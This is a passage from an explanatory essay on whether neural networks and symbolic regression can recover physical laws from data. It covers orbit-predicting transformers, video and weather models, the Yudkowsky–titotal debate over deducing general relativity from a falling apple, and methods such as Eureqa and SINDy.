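gives exactly the same motion for any choice of G, because the bracket is always zero. A longer recording can't help, since the energy never leaves E₀. A second recording at energy E₁ rules out most of these rivals, but (E − E₀)(E − E₁)G survives it, and the same trick works for any finite number of recordings.

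Observations of a chaotic system can be enough to fix its law. The Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, never repeats itself, and its path runs through a set with a fractal dimension of about 2.06. If a power series can describe a function of three variables, that function cannot be zero on a set of dimension greater than 2 unless it is zero everywhere. One complete, exact recording therefore fixes the law among all laws that power series can describe. Shumaylov and colleagues also prove a version for noisy recordings, which requires the law to be a combination of finitely many known terms.

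The subtitle, *Discovery Requires Chaos*, is stronger than the paper's own text supports. One of its examples is a point that spirals into the centre, as a pendulum does when friction slows it. The motion is not chaotic, but its path crosses every line through the centre infinitely often, which is enough to fix the law. The law of a frictionless oscillator can also be identified if the learner knows a suitable conservation law in advance and considers only laws of a particular form. In practice, then, programs that recover the laws of regular systems such as orbits succeed because someone has narrowed the candidate laws or because they have many different recordings.

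The theory for many recordings is less developed. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (2026) reports that nobody had worked out the general conditions under which several observed solutions determine an equation uniquely and stably, and it derives some bounds.

### General relativity from a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, made a much stronger claim about passive data in his story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, a civilisation in which Einsteins are common receives pictures from a universe with unfamiliar physics, at one bit per second and with ten years between pictures. Its scientists work out much of that universe's physics from the first three. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under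 direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. He added that it might guess general relativity from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

The standard of efficiency behind this claim is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no real computer could carry out. It considers every rule that a program could compute, gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of program length, and adjusts the weights as data arrive. Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Even so, if a program for general relativity took 8,000 bits, 8,000 bits of perfectly relevant evidence might in principle be enough to single it out. One uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds over 7 million bits.

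The difficulty is that, as Yudkowsky himself notes, a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. At 30 frames per second, three frames span a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple released from rest falls about 2 centimetres. The three positions give one estimate of its acceleration. By Newton's law the acceleration grows slightly as the apple nears the Earth's centre, but over this fall that changes its position by about 0.025 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. A webcam can't detect this change, nor can it detect the corrections from general relativity, which are of the order of one part in a billion.

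titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, set out the objections at length in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Two apples fall side by side and do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. By Newton's formula, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move little more than a nanometre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the learner has to suppose that there is an object out of view some 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture. Other explanations need no such object. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship.

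titotal illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both came from computer graphics software that used neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. The pictures were therefore compatible with a world that had neither. One possible answer is that a real photograph holds more physics than a rendered one, for instance in the way that a lens spreads the colours. That would be evidence about light, however, and a webcam records only three colour values per pixel.

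The two sides differ partly over what the claim means. titotal takes it to mean that the superintelligence would find the right theory probable. Yudkowsky wrote only that it would be considering the theory, which is easier to defend. Einstein's own route to general relativity started from the fact that a falling object looks the same in a gravitational field as in an accelerating spaceship, so the ambiguity in the video might itself suggest the theory. But Solomonoff induction includes every computable theory before the first frame arrives. For the frames to matter, they must change the theories' relative standing. By Bayes' rule, for any two theories A and B,

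P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If A and B predict the same frames equally well, the first factor on the right is 1, so their relative weights don't change. Any preference between them must come from the starting weights.

Yudkowsky's defence is that the starting weights should go a long way towards choosing between laws that fit the same data. In *Einstein's Speed* he imagines an Earth where physicists explained the unexpected drift in Mercury's orbit by adding one correction after another to Newton's theory, until someone unified the corrections as general relativity. People there would insist that nobody could have reached the theory from Mercury alone, since many ad hoc theories fit the same drift. In our world Einstein reached it without those corrections. This is good evidence that a preference for simple laws can replace a lot of data. But Einstein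 also had Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's equations and special relativity, which rested on centuries of experiments, and a superintelligence with three frames would have none of these.

A small contest inspired by the story also gives the defence some support. The organiser published an unlabelled file of numbers and gave readers two weeks to find the rule that had generated it. They found it in two days. The short rule took two numbers x and y from a queue and put back xy + 1, x − y and y − x, halving any number that grew too large. In *alien message contest solution*, the organiser says the puzzle was too easy, partly because the file recorded everything the system did. Measurements of only a few parts of a larger system, such as a video of an apple, would have been harder to decode.

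A preference for simplicity also has to suit the world being studied, as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest. On the circular orbit, it might well favour the wrong law for planets, because an acceleration of r is shorter to write than 1/r². A learner that already described forces by their flux through surfaces in three-dimensional space might favour the inverse-square law instead, since only that force has the same flux through every sphere around the source.

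Even a simple law may not be identifiable. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) studies linear systems in which most quantities do not directly influence one another. According to *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026), which summarises the result, such systems have a real chance of being unidentifiable, unlike systems in which everything influences everything else. For example, if a quantity depends on two others that never change, a single recording shows only their combined effect.

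### Recordings and chosen experiments

A learner that can choose its experiments can also look for a situation in which rival laws make different predictions. *LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that fits several candidate equations to the data so far, simulates each from various starting states, and requests a new recording from a state where their predictions diverge most. If two candidates predict widely separated paths, the true path must be far from at least one of them.

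Abhyankar and colleagues compared methods on 63 simulated systems. PySR, a widely used program that searches for formulas, recovered the right form for 18.7 per cent of the equations when it had one fixed recording per system. Its typical squared error was about 300 times larger from a new starting state than on the original recording, so it had often found an equation that fitted the recording but was not the law. A version of PySR that could request recordings from new starting states recovered 62.3 per cent of the equations, and the new program recovered 70.8 per cent.

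Much of this gain seems to come from having varied starting states, however they are chosen. In a separate test on 30 systems, the full program recovered 26, while a version that picked its starting states at random, with the same number of requests, recovered 23. With only one run per system, the difference could be luck. Selecting data also did not guarantee success, since another program that did so recovered only 2.6 per cent of the equations in the main comparison. *How Low Can You Go?* (2026) found a clearer benefit when data are very scarce. A program that sampled where its uncertainty was greatest needed significantly fewer samples than one that sampled at random.

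All these programs worked with simulations, which can easily start a system in any state. Real experimenters have fewer options, and *ALDER* (2026) describes a program that selects its experiments within limits on feasibility, cost and safety. Astronomers cannot move a planet, but their observations can still fix a law if the relevant quantities happen to vary enough. Comets, for example, have far more elongated orbits than planets do. The term m₁ + m₂ in Newton's version of Kepler's third law is almost constant across the solar system, but pairs of stars with similar masses reveal it.

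Observing ordinary scenes, for however long, is not enough to reveal the gravitational attraction between small objects, because air currents and friction swamp it. Henry Cavendish detected it in the 1790s by placing lead balls of about 160 kilograms near smaller ones on a suspended rod, inside an enclosure that kept out draughts, and measuring how far the rod turned.

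## Whether accurate prediction means a law has been learned

Vafa and colleagues trained their transformer on 10 million solar systems, with orbits of many sizes and shapes around stars of different masses. Few rival force laws would fit all of these orbits, though many would fit a single circular one. Even when the transformer predicted a hundred time steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had stayed where it was. It must therefore have some rule that works for orbits, which could be Newton's, Kepler's or a collection of shortcuts.

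### Giving a trained network a new task

Since the network is a black box, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it learned something new. A physicist who knows Newton's laws can infer a lot from a few measurements, because the laws restrict what the others can be. If training on orbits had given the network the same laws, it should also generalise from a few examples in a Newtonian way. Their test, the inductive bias probe, has four steps:

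1. Make up a quantity that depends only on the Newtonian state, such as a random weighted sum of positions, velocities and masses, and calculate it for 100 orbits.
2. Continue training the network on these 100 examples, a step called fine-tuning, and have it predict the made-up quantity for other orbits.
3. Repeat this with 100 different made-up quantities, starting from the same trained network each time.
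4. Compare the predictions for pairs of orbits. If the network relies on the state, two planets in nearly the same state should get nearly the same prediction in every run, and planets in different states should usually get different ones.

For comparison, a simple model that received the true state went through the same procedure. Unlike that model, the network often made similar predictions for planets in very different states, and different predictions for planets in nearly the same state.

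The logic is easier to see in the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of discs and different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on records of games, gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the networks on a few labelled games. A network that kept track of the board would give the same answer for any two games that reached the same board. The networks nearly always proposed legal moves, but they did poorly on this test. They tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, because predicting a legal move rarely requires telling such boards apart.

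A network that scores low on the probe may still have learned something about the state from training. In the Othello test, an untrained transformer did about as well as the trained one at giving equal boards equal answers (0.71 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect) and better at telling different boards apart (0.84 against 0.62). But when both then learned to judge which colour had more discs, which depends only on the board, the trained network was right 96 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75 per cent. Training had evidently taught it something about the board that the probe did not detect. Among the trained networks, though, those that scored higher on the probe tended to learn such tasks better.

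### Asking the network for forces

Newton's law gives the force on a planet directly from the state, so Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the orbit network to predict forces. They began with the solar system's eight planets. The network received the true force at 1 per cent of the points on each orbit, scaled so that the largest force on each orbit was 1, and had to predict the rest. The true forces all point at the Sun, but many of the network's predictions did not. A simple method that received the true state and copied from the two most similar labelled points did well.

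The next test covered 10,000 simulated systems and only the strength of the force. Vafa and colleagues applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula, to the network's predictions, using the distance r and the masses m₁ and m₂ of the two bodies. They ran it on five random samples of predictions, which they call galaxies:

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
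| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these resembles m₁m₂/r², and three leave out the distance. When the simple method with the true state made the predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But one network made all the predictions, and the search could combine only a few operations, including sines and cosines. A safer conclusion is that no short formula in these three quantities fitted the predictions well, and that each result therefore depended on chance features of its sample.

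This test also requires knowing the planet's mass, which the recorded orbits do not contain. In Newton's equation, a planet's acceleration depends on the star's mass M but not on the planet's own mass m, so a light planet and a heavy one with the same starting position and velocity follow the same path. But the force on the planet, GMm/r², is proportional to m. In the simulations, m ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ solar masses, so the forces on two planets with identical recorded orbits could differ by a factor of 10,000.

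A planet's mass might also show in its pull on other bodies, but Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another and describe the star's motion as negligible. Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 astronomical units, less than the steps of about 0.014 in which the network received positions. To make up for the missing masses, the fine-tuning data included the true force at two points on every test orbit. Since G, M and m stay the same along an orbit, one such point fixes their product, and the force elsewhere follows from 1/r². But the network then had to memorise a separate constant for each of a thousand orbits, whereas the simple method received the masses directly. Part of the gap between them may therefore come from the missing masses, a problem that asking for acceleration instead of force would have avoided.

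Two other results do not have this weakness. In the solar-system test, the predictions were poor even though the scaling had removed the planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, with positions measured from their common centre of mass. The heavier body stays closer to the centre in proportion to its mass, so the positions give the ratio of the masses, and the period gives their sum through Newton's version of Kepler's third law. The data therefore contained both masses, but the formula search returned m₁/eʳ.

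Three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) did little better on a smaller version of the test. For each of five solar systems, the model received 450 positions of a planet, with numbers for ten of them, and had to predict the numbers for the rest. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. The models did not need to know the planet's mass in this test, because any one of the ten numbers fixes the constant in the force law. Most of their predictions were poor, even though text about Newton's law is common in such models' training data.

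### From ellipses to forces

Vafa and colleagues point out that another type of network, with Newton's laws of motion built in, did recover the law of gravitation. Liu and colleagues looked for weaker assumptions that would let an ordinary transformer do the same, and traced the transformer's failure to three design choices.

The first was the treatment of space. The original network divided each axis into 7,000 bins and handled each bin like a word. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers, 768 in this case, which start out random and change during training. At first, the lists for two neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

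Liu and colleagues used linear probing to measure how well the network had learned this. They searched for the weighted sum of a bin's 768 numbers that best matched the bin's true coordinate. For the original trained network, the match had an R² of only 0.86. On the resulting map, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds, one for each quadrant. A network with such a poor map can't accurately work out a planet's distance from the Sun, let alone the force. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store a better map in a form that linear probing can't detect.

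In smaller experiments with a single oscillating coordinate, the map improved with more data and with fewer bins. The unexplained share of the variation followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of positions in the training data. After doubling the number of bins, one would need about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

The alternative is to enter coordinates as ordinary numbers, so the network has the map from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it predicted less well than bins. A network generating an orbit uses each predicted position as input for the next, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the Sun or flies away. Bins limit this drift because every prediction must be one of a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues solved the problem by adding random noise to the past positions during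 training while keeping the correct next position as the target. This taught the network to correct errors in its input, and it then predicted better than the best network with bins at every amount of data they tried.

Newton's law still did not appear. What remained was the length of the history that the network could use. Over a short time step Δt, a planet with acceleration **a** moves so that

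**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it. Two past positions are therefore enough, provided that the network can work out the acceleration. A network with a hundred past positions can fit an ellipse instead. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different lengths of history and used linear probes to look for the force and for the ellipse's dimensions and orientation in their internal activity:

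| Past positions | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The short history had produced a Newtonian network and the long history a Keplerian one. The Keplerian network made the more accurate predictions.

### Why the narrower rule predicted better

Liu and colleagues attribute the Keplerian network's advantage to its tolerance of noise. If every past position has an independent error of the same size, extending a straight line through the last two positions multiplies that error by √5, or about 2.2, and the next prediction then uses this less accurate position. Fitting an ellipse to a hundred positions averages out most of the errors.

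A network could also do well on the test by repeating the ellipse it had been shown. The networks received 50 positions and had to generate the next 50. For more than half of the range of orbit sizes, the first 50 positions already cover a full revolution.

A researcher who trained both networks and kept the more accurate one would have discarded the one that learned the force law. Liu and colleagues tried a history of two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs no more. If the law had been unknown, they would not have had this reason to accept worse predictions.

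The Keplerian network would be at a disadvantage in unfamiliar situations. If a spacecraft fired its engine, the Newtonian network could compute the new velocity from two positions after the burn and continue from there. The Keplerian network's history would mix positions from two ellipses for nearly a hundred steps.

Even the Newtonian network learned only part of Newton's law. All the training orbits were around a star of the same mass, so the force varied only with the planet's position, and the network could not learn how the force depends on the star's mass. If the star suddenly lost half its mass, the network would keep predicting the old acceleration, so it would predict a continued orbit when the planet should escape.

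### What a probe can show

Liu and colleagues had to calculate the true force at every point before they could find it inside the network. They note that a probe can find only what researchers already know to look for. The inductive bias probe has the same limitation, since someone must first propose a state. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports that researchers test on known laws anyway because a network that passes those tests deserves more trust where nobody knows the truth. When the law is unknown, researchers can still compare a network's predictions with new observations made under changed conditions. They don't need a formula to do this, though the comparison won't give them one.

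A probe can also find the right quantity in a model whose predictions are wrong. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, built such a model of a pole balanced on a moving cart. The model's internal state was the true state, so the probe's R² stayed at 1 even when they added errors to the rule that produced the next state. Those errors made the predictions worse and the pole harder to control.

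Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested three learning systems that control simple machines with the help of an internal model. Some performed their tasks well even though their internal predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps. One of them, TD-MPC2, has separate parts that learn to estimate rewards and choose actions. When the researchers removed these parts and planned the actions with the internal model alone, performance on the pendulum and the cart fell sharply if the system had learned from images. The other parts had therefore been compensating for an inaccurate model.

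Networks that predict orbits can similarly report a physical quantity accurately without predicting motion correctly. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to report a planet's angular momentum as well as its next position. This improved the transformers' forecasts, even though the forecasts did not directly use the reported value. But the researchers caution that reporting physical quantities more accurately does not automatically make the predicted motion more reliable over long periods.

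It is easier to tell whether a network has learned a rule or only approximates it when the rule is exact. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, used 8-by-8 grids of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and its number of black neighbours, from 0 to 8, so a table of 18 entries contains the whole rule. The networks received eight frames produced by a rule absent from their training data and had to generate the next eight.

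A standard image network got 96.3 per cent of the cells right, but only 18.9 per cent of its sequences were error-free. Since a sequence contains 512 cells, even 99.9 per cent accuracy per cell would leave errors in about two sequences in five if the errors were independent. As with the orbits, directing the network to nearby information helped. When Guo and Liu gave a small transformer each cell's neighbourhood in the previous frame, its share of error-free sequences rose from 25.8 to 99.9 per cent.

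### Learning from video

A network that learns from video has to find the objects as well as the law, whereas coordinates already separate a planet from its surroundings. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators from scratch on up to 3 million simulated clips of balls that moved steadily, collided or fell. For steady motion at sizes and speeds within the training range, one large network had a velocity error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 that came from measuring velocities alone in the true videos. Outside that range the error was 0.427, and neither larger networks nor more clips consistently reduced it.

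The networks seemed to copy the most similar training example. A network trained on fast balls moving in both directions could make a slow ball reverse direction for no reason. A network trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball. The networks did better with new combinations of familiar objects. As Kang and colleagues increased the variety of combinations in training, the share of implausible videos the networks produced fell from 67 to 10 per cent.

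More recent results with larger networks are more favourable. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took six video generators already trained on large amounts of video and trained them further on simulated lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The loss function contained no physical law and measured only how well the generated video matched the simulation.

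They paid special attention to an effect that a common simplification leaves out. The force that returns a pendulum to its lowest point is proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle of the swing. Textbooks often replace sin θ with θ, which is nearly the same for small swings, and the simplified pendulum then has the same period T₀ however far it swings. For the full equation, a pendulum released at angle θ₀, in radians, has the period

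T = T₀(1 + θ₀²/16 + …)

A pendulum swing from 60 degrees takes 7.1 per cent longer than one from 10 degrees. Wide swings were rare in the training videos. The difference between the full and simplified equations was only 0.74 per cent as large as the swing, measured by squared displacement.

After seeing two seconds of motion, five of the six networks reproduced the longer period. To check whether the networks had copied it from those two seconds, Li and colleagues replaced them with the motion of a simplified pendulum, and most of the effect remained. This is good evidence that a network can learn more of a law than a simplified model contains, even when the difference is a tiny part of the data. However, the full equation had generated the videos, so the difference was known to be there.

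The experiment also showed that a network can learn a law and still fail to apply it. When Hunyuan, one of the five networks, received a single frame of a lamp held at 60 degrees, it generated a video in which the lamp stayed in mid-air. When it received two seconds of motion ending in the same position, the lamp swung correctly. A single frame shows no velocity, and Hunyuan apparently failed to treat the lamp as starting from rest. Only Wan usually did so. The earlier failures with balls need another explanation, because Kang and colleagues supplied three frames, which are enough to determine a velocity.

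Prior training may be part of that explanation. Li and colleagues also trained two networks on the lamp videos from scratch. On ordinary test cases their errors were about half as large as Wan's, and with two seconds of history they too reproduced the longer period. But when they started from a single frame at a wide angle, the lamp lost its shape, and they merged three lamps into one. Wan handled these cases. After training on lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres, it also swung lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres at roughly the right periods, though these lengths are only modestly outside the training range. As with the orbits, the networks that were more accurate on familiar cases had the narrower rule.

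Sudden events were harder to simulate. When a version of Wan learned to simulate a block that rocks and strikes the floor, the block lost only 31 per cent of the rotational speed it should have lost at each impact.

A network's internal activity can also contain physical information that its videos do not reflect. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran real and simulated clips backwards through video generators and trained linear probes to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones. Probes on the best network averaged 81 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. Probes on the compressed video that entered the network reached only 50 per cent, so the information arose inside the network. Yet the same networks can generate videos that break physical laws. A yes-or-no judgement about whether a clip is possible also requires far less than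 a law that fixes how fast something falls.

Networks trained to describe images have trouble with physical quantities. *NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about simulated objects in realistic scenes. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The largest models of most families scored between 25 and 35 per cent across the types of question. On average, the models identified materials correctly 42.6 per cent of the time, but they scored between 23.6 and 34.0 per cent on properties such as density. A few models did better when the relevant part of the image was hidden, which suggests that they had relied on general knowledge from text. These questions mostly test whether a model can find the state, and a model that misjudges a mass would get the motion wrong even with the right law.

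### Disturbing the weather

Some networks now forecast the weather about as well as conventional programs that solve equations for the motion of air. These networks learn from records of past weather. Good forecasts alone do not show whether they respond to a change as air would. Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested this in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* by applying artificial disturbances to Pangu-Weather, a global forecasting network. In real air, the effects of a local disturbance spread at a limited speed. Nothing in the network's training imposed such a limit, so Hakim and Masanam expected the effects to appear all over the globe at once.

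Hakim and Masanam started the model from average seasonal conditions, which are smoother than any real day in the training data. When they warmed part of the tropical atmosphere by a tenth of a degree per day, waves spread gradually towards higher latitudes over about 20 days, much as theory predicts. A patch of low pressure in the Atlantic grew into a hurricane only if its pressure was at least about 5 hectopascals below normal. When they also removed all water vapour from the air, even a strong disturbance died away, which is consistent with real hurricanes getting their energy from condensing vapour.

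A more demanding test began with an area of low pressure high above the North Pacific, without the wind that would normally accompany it. Outside the tropics, air is usually close to geostrophic balance, in which the push towards low pressure cancels the sideways deflection due to the Earth's rotation, so the wind blows along lines of equal pressure. Air at rest beside a low should first flow inwards and then turn. In the network's forecast, the wind blew inwards at about 5 metres per second after an hour. It then strengthened and turned clockwise, and after six hours it blew nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure.

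Hakim and Masanam conclude that the network has encoded realistic physics. Their evidence is qualitative, because they did not run the same experiments in a conventional weather model. They also derived the disturbances for the storm experiments from statistical patterns in past weather, so the disturbances looked like the beginnings of real storms. The low without wind did not, so that experiment is stronger evidence that the network had learned more than how familiar storms develop.

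Others have since tried less realistic conditions. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes a test in which a network from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts started with an ocean that was calm except for isolated patches of swell. In its forecast, the long swell waves crossed entire ocean basins, as wave physics predicts, while winds raised new waves.

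*Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) added random errors to the networks' starting conditions, as large as the normal variation in each quantity. Aurora and SFNO removed the noise and then produced realistic weather. Pangu-Weather reduced it but settled into unrealistic patterns, while the forecasts of GraphCast and AIFS were badly wrong. Even the results from Aurora and SFNO are ambiguous evidence that a network has learned physics, because it could also produce realistic weather by replacing an unusual input with one resembling its training data.

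A forecast can also look realistic while breaking a known balance. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) compared a regional network with a conventional model during storm Poly. The network's winds were much further from geostrophic balance. Smoothing the network's output brought its winds close to the conventional model's, so the network had roughly the right relation between pressure and wind over large distances but not in fine detail.

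## Extracting equations from data and from trained networks

Even if a network such as Pangu-Weather has encoded realistic physics, nobody can compare its rule with a textbook equation until someone writes the rule down. The argument for machine-made laws therefore needs its third premise, that people can extract the law and state it. Some programs fit a formula to the observations, while others fit one to part of a trained network. Both approaches have recovered Newton's law of gravitation, but only after researchers had decided much of the form the formula could take.

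### Evolving formulas

BACON combined quantities by fixed rules, whereas most symbolic regression programs alter formulas at random and keep the better ones. These programs store each formula as an expression tree. The tree for the gravitational force m₁m₂/r² has a division sign at the top. Below it are two multiplication signs, one with m₁ and m₂ as its branches and the other with r and r. The tree has seven nodes, and this count measures the formula's length.

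The search imitates breeding:

1. Create a population of small random trees.
2. Adjust the numerical constants in each tree to fit the data, and measure the remaining error.
3. Discard the trees that have large errors for their length.
4. Make new trees from the survivors. A mutation changes one node or branch, for instance turning r × r into r + r, and a crossover swaps branches between two trees.
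5. Return to step 2.

PySR, the program that Abhyankar and colleagues used for comparison, works this way. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) describes how it evolves several populations in parallel and alternates evolution with simplifying the formulas and adjusting their constants. Testing every possible formula is feasible only when the formulas are very short. Ten symbols can form ten million strings of seven symbols and a million billion strings of fifteen.

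A longer formula can nearly always fit the data a little better, if only by fitting the noise, so the program needs a way to weigh error against length. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, took the best formula of each length and gave it the score

(drop in the logarithm of the error) / (increase in length)

relative to the next shorter one. Suppose that the best formulas with 5, 7 and 15 nodes have errors of 0.40, 0.020 and 0.018. The step from 5 to 7 nodes scores ln(20)/2, or about 1.5, and the step from 7 to 15 scores about 0.013, so the rule selects the formula with seven nodes.

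This is usually sensible, but it would also discard a small, real correction. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x² and x² + log x. When x is 100, the logarithm adds less than 5 to 10,000, so slight noise hides it, although the extra term might matter a great deal to a scientist. A program that prefers short formulas can therefore simplify nature much as physicists do.

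Physical units can shorten the search, since both sides of an equation must have the same units. Suppose that a planet's period P depends only on its distance a, in metres, and on the Sun's GM, in cubic metres per second squared. If P is proportional to a^α (GM)^β, the metres cancel only if α + 3β = 0, and the result is in seconds only if −2β = 1. Therefore β = −1/2 and α = 3/2, which gives

P = C√(a³/GM)

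This is Kepler's third law, and the program only has to find the number C, which is 2π. But somebody had to supply GM, and choosing it assumes that the Sun's gravity governs the orbit. If the planet's mass m is also on the list, units no longer determine the formula, because the ratio m/M has no units and any function of it could multiply the right-hand side. In Newton's version of the law, that function is 1/√(1 + m/M).

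Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark's program AI Feynman (2020) shortens the search by looking for properties such as symmetries in the data. For example, if a force stays the same when both bodies move by the same amount, it depends only on the difference between their positions, so one variable can replace two.

### Eureqa and its scoring rule

Schmidt and Lipson used an evolutionary algorithm to search for quantities that stay constant as a system moves. Physics World's *Algorithm discovers physical laws* (2009) reported that their program had found exact energy and momentum relations for masses on springs and for single and double pendulums. According to Science News, the program received a double pendulum's angles and velocities, quantities a physicist would choose.

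A search for constant quantities has to avoid trivial answers. The number 7 stays constant during any motion, and so does sin²θ + cos²θ. Schmidt and Lipson therefore scored a formula f by whether its derivatives correctly predicted how one variable changes relative to another. Hillar and Sommer proved that the rule, as published for systems with more than two variables, cannot tell any formula from any other. Let s be the measured ratio dx/dy between the changes in two variables x and y. The rule calculates

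(∂f/∂y + s ∂f/∂x) / (∂f/∂x + (1/s) ∂f/∂y)

and compares the result with s. Multiplying the denominator by s gives the numerator, so the result is s for every f, and every formula gets a perfect score.

Since the program had found real energy laws, Hillar and Sommer inferred that it had used a different rule, which favours formulas that bring

(∂f/∂y) / (∂f/∂x) ± (dx/dt) / (dy/dt)

close to zero. Let x be a position and y its velocity v. With the plus sign, the condition becomes

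v ∂f/∂x + (dv/dt) ∂f/∂v = 0

The energy satisfies this because of Hamilton's equations, a version of Newtonian mechanics that derives a system's motion from its energy. With the minus sign, let f be the Lagrangian ½mv² − V(x), where V is the potential energy. The condition then reduces to

m dv/dt = −∂V/∂x

which is Newton's second law. Hillar and Sommer concluded that the claim to have used no prior physics "appears to be false".

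Their inference would explain why Schmidt and Lipson originally found the double pendulum's energy but not its Lagrangian. A double pendulum's kinetic energy contains the product of its two angular velocities, and the minus-sign rule fails for such a system.

The criticism is weaker for a system with a single position and velocity. There the left side of the plus-sign condition is the rate at which f changes, so the condition only requires f to stay constant. With several positions, f stays constant as long as the terms for all positions and velocities sum to zero. A rule that requires the terms for one position and its velocity to sum to zero on their own assumes more, and Hamilton's equations justify the extra assumption.

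*Science*, which had published the original paper, rejected Hillar and Sommer's comment. They had first posted the critique in 2009 as *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, and Schmidt wrote a rebuttal the same year. Hillar and Sommer proposed putting the physics into the scoring rule openly, by measuring how well f satisfies Hamilton's equations. They tried this on Schmidt and Lipson's oscillator recordings, with formulas of the form αv² + βxv² + γx². The best fit was 0.5v² + 3x², which has the right form for an oscillator's energy.

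### Choosing terms from a list

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, replaced the open-ended search with a selection from a list. Their method, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), relies on the fact that many laws of motion contain only a few terms. It has five steps:

1. Record the system's state at many moments, and measure or calculate how fast each part of it is changing.
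2. List candidate terms for the law.
3. Find the coefficients that best fit the rates of change, using all the candidates at once.
4. Set every coefficient smaller than a threshold λ to zero.
5. Fit the remaining terms again, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until no more terms drop out.

A weight on a spring, slowed by friction, shows how this works. Let x be its position and v its velocity, and suppose that the true law is

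dv/dt = −2x − 0.3v

An experimenter who does not know the law measures the acceleration in nine states, with errors of up to 0.1:

| | v = −1 | v = 0 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| x = 1 | −1.6 | −1.9 | −2.4 |
| x = 2 | −3.6 | −4.1 | −4.2 |

The candidates are 1, x, v, x², xv and v². Minimising the sum of the squared errors gives

dv/dt = −0.056 − 1.950x − 0.375v − 0.017x² + 0.025xv + 0.083v²

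All six coefficients differ from zero because the four false terms help to fit the measurement errors. With λ = 0.1, those four terms drop out, and the new fit is

dv/dt = −1.98x − 0.35v

Both coefficients are now closer to the true values, and neither falls below the threshold, so the procedure stops.

The result depends on λ. The false constant and v² term would survive if λ were 0.04. With λ = 0.5, the friction term would drop out too, leaving dv/dt = −1.98x, the law of an oscillator that swings for ever. This is the same idealisation a physicist makes by ignoring friction. Brunton and colleagues recommend testing the results of several thresholds on data held back from the fit, and choosing the point beyond which extra terms bring little improvement.

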